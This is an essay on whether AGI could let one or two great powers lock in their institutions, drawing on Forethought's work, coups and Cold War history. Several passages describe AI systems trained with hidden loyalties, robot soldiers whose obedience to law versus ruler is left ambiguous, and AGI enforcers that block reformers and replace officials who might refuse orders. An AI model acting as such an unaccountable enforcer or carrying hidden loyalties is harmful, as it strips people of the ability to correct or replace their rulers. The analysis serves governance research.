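Institutions usually change because their leaders die, their successors want different things, and officials reinterpret the rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove these causes. They concluded that an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years, if it had the backing of most of the world's economic and military power.

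Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how this might work:

- Engineers train an AGI to understand a constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
- The government puts the AGI in charge of its police and military machines, or builds those machines to obey the constitution and consult the AGI about unclear cases.
- It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
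- It regularly restarts an original copy to check that the working versions still have the same goals.

Forethought compares the last step to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Human judges can only interpret what the founders wrote, and those interpretations change over generations.

Rulers wouldn't need all of this at the start. Forethought suggests that leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. A 90 percent chance of getting through each stage would give them about a 48 percent chance of getting through the first seven, which total 1,270 years. If they instead faced a constant 10 percent risk of losing power every decade, their chance of lasting that long would be about one in 650,000. The tiny chance that a two-power order with a 50-year half-life would last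 a thousand years is therefore less reassuring if AI lets rulers keep reducing the risk.

There are good reasons to doubt the argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his own case that this century could shape the very long-term future. He described his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy", with only informal notes by Riedel to support it. *AGI and Lock-in* later gave a much more detailed account, but nobody has built an AI system that reliably keeps to a complicated goal for even a few decades. If the original AGI misunderstood the constitution, perfect copying would preserve the mistake. Such a copy might also be a poor judge of problems nobody had imagined when the original was trained.

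The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power that dominated the Earth would still have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. That is a reason not to call its rule eternal, but a bad order would be a disaster even if it lasted only about 100 million years.

A more immediate problem is that no institution in a two-power world is backed by most of the world's power. Each power would have to preserve its institutions against a strong rival, or the two would have to work together to preserve them.

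### Could each power freeze its own sphere?

Two unchangeable systems could coexist only if neither could conquer or subvert the other. Forethought thinks this is possible if defence becomes and remains much easier than attack. Nuclear weapons already make invading a great power extremely dangerous, but they do little against hacking or propaganda. In the past, new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches, so the two systems would be more secure if few important technologies were left to discover.

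Each government would also have to prevent change at home. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused coup leaders' orders to storm the Russian parliament.

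Refusal can stop a government only if enough people refuse at the same time. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other officers obeyed, and the army killed at least several hundred people.

AI could remove even this unreliable check. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a ruler could replace soldiers, officials and striking workers with AI systems loyal only to him. Unlike the Soviet methods that Casey studied, these systems could protect a ruler from mass protests as well as coups, because they could police crowds and replace officers who might plot against him.

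Rivalry between two powers makes this more likely. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a dispute with a rival country. The robots' makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. A government that feared falling behind would have less time to find and fix a flaw like that.

Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers, checking it for hidden loyalties, and making sure no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would help more against a single leader who wanted to seize power than against a ruling party that wanted to keep it.

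AI could also keep a country's leaders or their goals from changing. Mao Zedong's death in 1976 allowed new leaders to reverse many of his economic policies, and Mikhail Gorbachev changed the Soviet Union's goals after rising through the Communist Party. Forethought points out that future rulers might live much longer, or might arrange for AI systems with their values to rule after they died. An AGI that enforced the founders' constitution could block a reformer like Gorbachev even if he won every office in the country.

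The same technology could make client regimes more durable. If a sponsor supplied AI police instead of training human officers, the client's ruler would have less to fear from his own army. But he would depend heavily on the sponsor for updates and repairs, and the sponsor might have built the machines to obey it rather than him. A great power could then control many countries with very few troops.

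Competition would still put some pressure on a frozen system, as it did on the Soviet Union, but the pressure would be weaker if an AI-run economy could grow quickly without free or contented citizens. The rival power might also not help people who wanted change, just as the United States did not fight for Hungary in 1956.

### Could the two powers rule together?

The United States and China might decide they have more to gain from keeping everyone else weak than from competing with each other. Forethought thinks two countries could make a treaty permanent by building all their military and police AI to obey it. Each would have to inspect the other's systems and be sure none had a hidden goal. This may become possible if researchers learn to read an AI's goals reliably from its internal workings.

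Such a treaty might begin as a safety measure. To keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, for example, the two governments might require a licence for every large data centre and frontier model in the world. They could then refuse licences to any country likely to become a third AI power. The same licensing system could prevent a catastrophe and protect the two governments from competition, so it would be hard to tell which purpose mattered more.

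Earlier attempts by two powers to keep out newcomers had mixed results. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the newly explored lands outside Europe between them. France, England and the Netherlands did not accept the division, and by the 1660s the Dutch had taken many of Portugal's trading posts in Asia.

The United States and the Soviet Union had more success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-armed states and requires all other members to forgo the weapons. The members made it permanent in 1995. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and most countries joined because they also benefited from having fewer nuclear-armed neighbours. Two rivals can therefore cooperate to limit newcomers, but the treaty gave them far less than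 joint rule.

The superpowers could not agree to use force against an emerging nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy raised China's nuclear programme with Khrushchev, who showed no interest in joint action. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration opposed an attack because it did not want the Soviet Union to crush China. This episode shows that a third state can worry both powers and still be useful to one of them against the other.

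Joint rule would also be risky for the weaker partner. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners could later do the same to the remaining 25. Similarly, if the United States and China made every other country powerless, the weaker of the two would have no possible ally if the stronger broke their treaty. Unless the treaty could bind both, the weaker power would be safer if some other states remained independent.

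American and Chinese cooperation on AI is still very limited. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests practical steps such as reporting incidents within about 72 hours, and says current efforts are not "a world government in waiting". It also notes that international regimes usually start with narrow measures and expand. Gradual expansion is encouraging for safety, but it could also lead to joint rule by the two countries.

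Some people think the two governments should make larger agreements soon. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* presents the case for making them while nobody knows who will benefit most from AGI, because the terms are then more likely to benefit everyone involved. Later terms would reflect who had become stronger. In a March 2026 comment on the proposal, a reader suggested that the United States and China build a joint "consensus" AI. But an agreement that is fair to both governments can still be terrible for the countries they leave out.

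### Would many powers be safer?

Joint rule is harder to arrange among many powers than between two. Suppose each government independently has an 80 percent chance of accepting an agreement and keeping to it. The chance that all do is 64 percent with two governments, 33 percent with five and 11 percent with ten. A larger group would therefore find it harder to form a cartel, but also harder to ban a dangerous kind of AI.

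People who dislike one political system may have more places to go if there are more powers. Even the two camps of the Cold War gave some people a choice. About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, before its government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. But more free countries would not have helped those who couldn't get past the wall, and AI could make borders much harder to cross secretly.

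A world with many powers might not stay that way. If fast AI growth let the largest economies pull away from the rest, it could speed up the long-run loss of great powers that Deutsch and Singer expected. If defence became very easy, small powers could survive, but each could also keep its own institutions from changing at less risk to itself. To protect both variety and the possibility of change, a system of many powers must let newcomers rise and existing members defend themselves.

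### What are two surviving value systems worth?

Suppose each great power independently has a 10 percent chance of adopting values that would lead to a very good future. The chance that at least one power has good values is 10 percent with one power, 19 percent with two and 65 percent with ten. But if the powers are equally strong, the average share of the world's resources under good values is 10 percent in every case. Having more powers reduces both the chance that bad values control everything and the chance that good values do.

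More variety therefore improves the average outcome only if good values can spread or powers with different values can cooperate. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which people with different moral views each think the world is better. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, one group wants to preserve wild nature and another wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If they fight for complete control, each gets an outcome worth 50 on average, but if they agree to reduce suffering in ways that do little harm to nature, each gets 60 for certain.

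Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* explains why some differences are easier to trade over than others. Two groups that want to fill the world with the worship of different gods have little to offer each other, but a religious group and an environmental one might both get most of what they want. Forethought also warns that concentrating power makes it less likely that any party to the bargain holds the right moral view. This is a reason to prefer many powers to two, but a stronger reason to avoid having only one.

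The danger of bargaining is that one side can threaten to do something the other thinks is terrible. For example, a government that cared nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a more compassionate rival gave it something. Carrying out such threats even occasionally could destroy much of what the two sides gained from cooperating. A single world ruler would have no rival to threaten, while ten powers would have many more opportunities than two to threaten one another. Two powers are therefore preferable to one mainly if they can prevent such threats, and many powers are preferable to two only if the many can prevent them too.

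The United States and China might compromise fairly easily if each mainly wanted to control its own territory and population. Both governments could then get nearly everything they wanted while many of their people got very little. A country where people can argue, organise and replace their leaders contains many value systems, whatever its government prefers. Two such countries could preserve more variety, and more chances to correct mistakes, than ten dictatorships with armies that never refuse an order.
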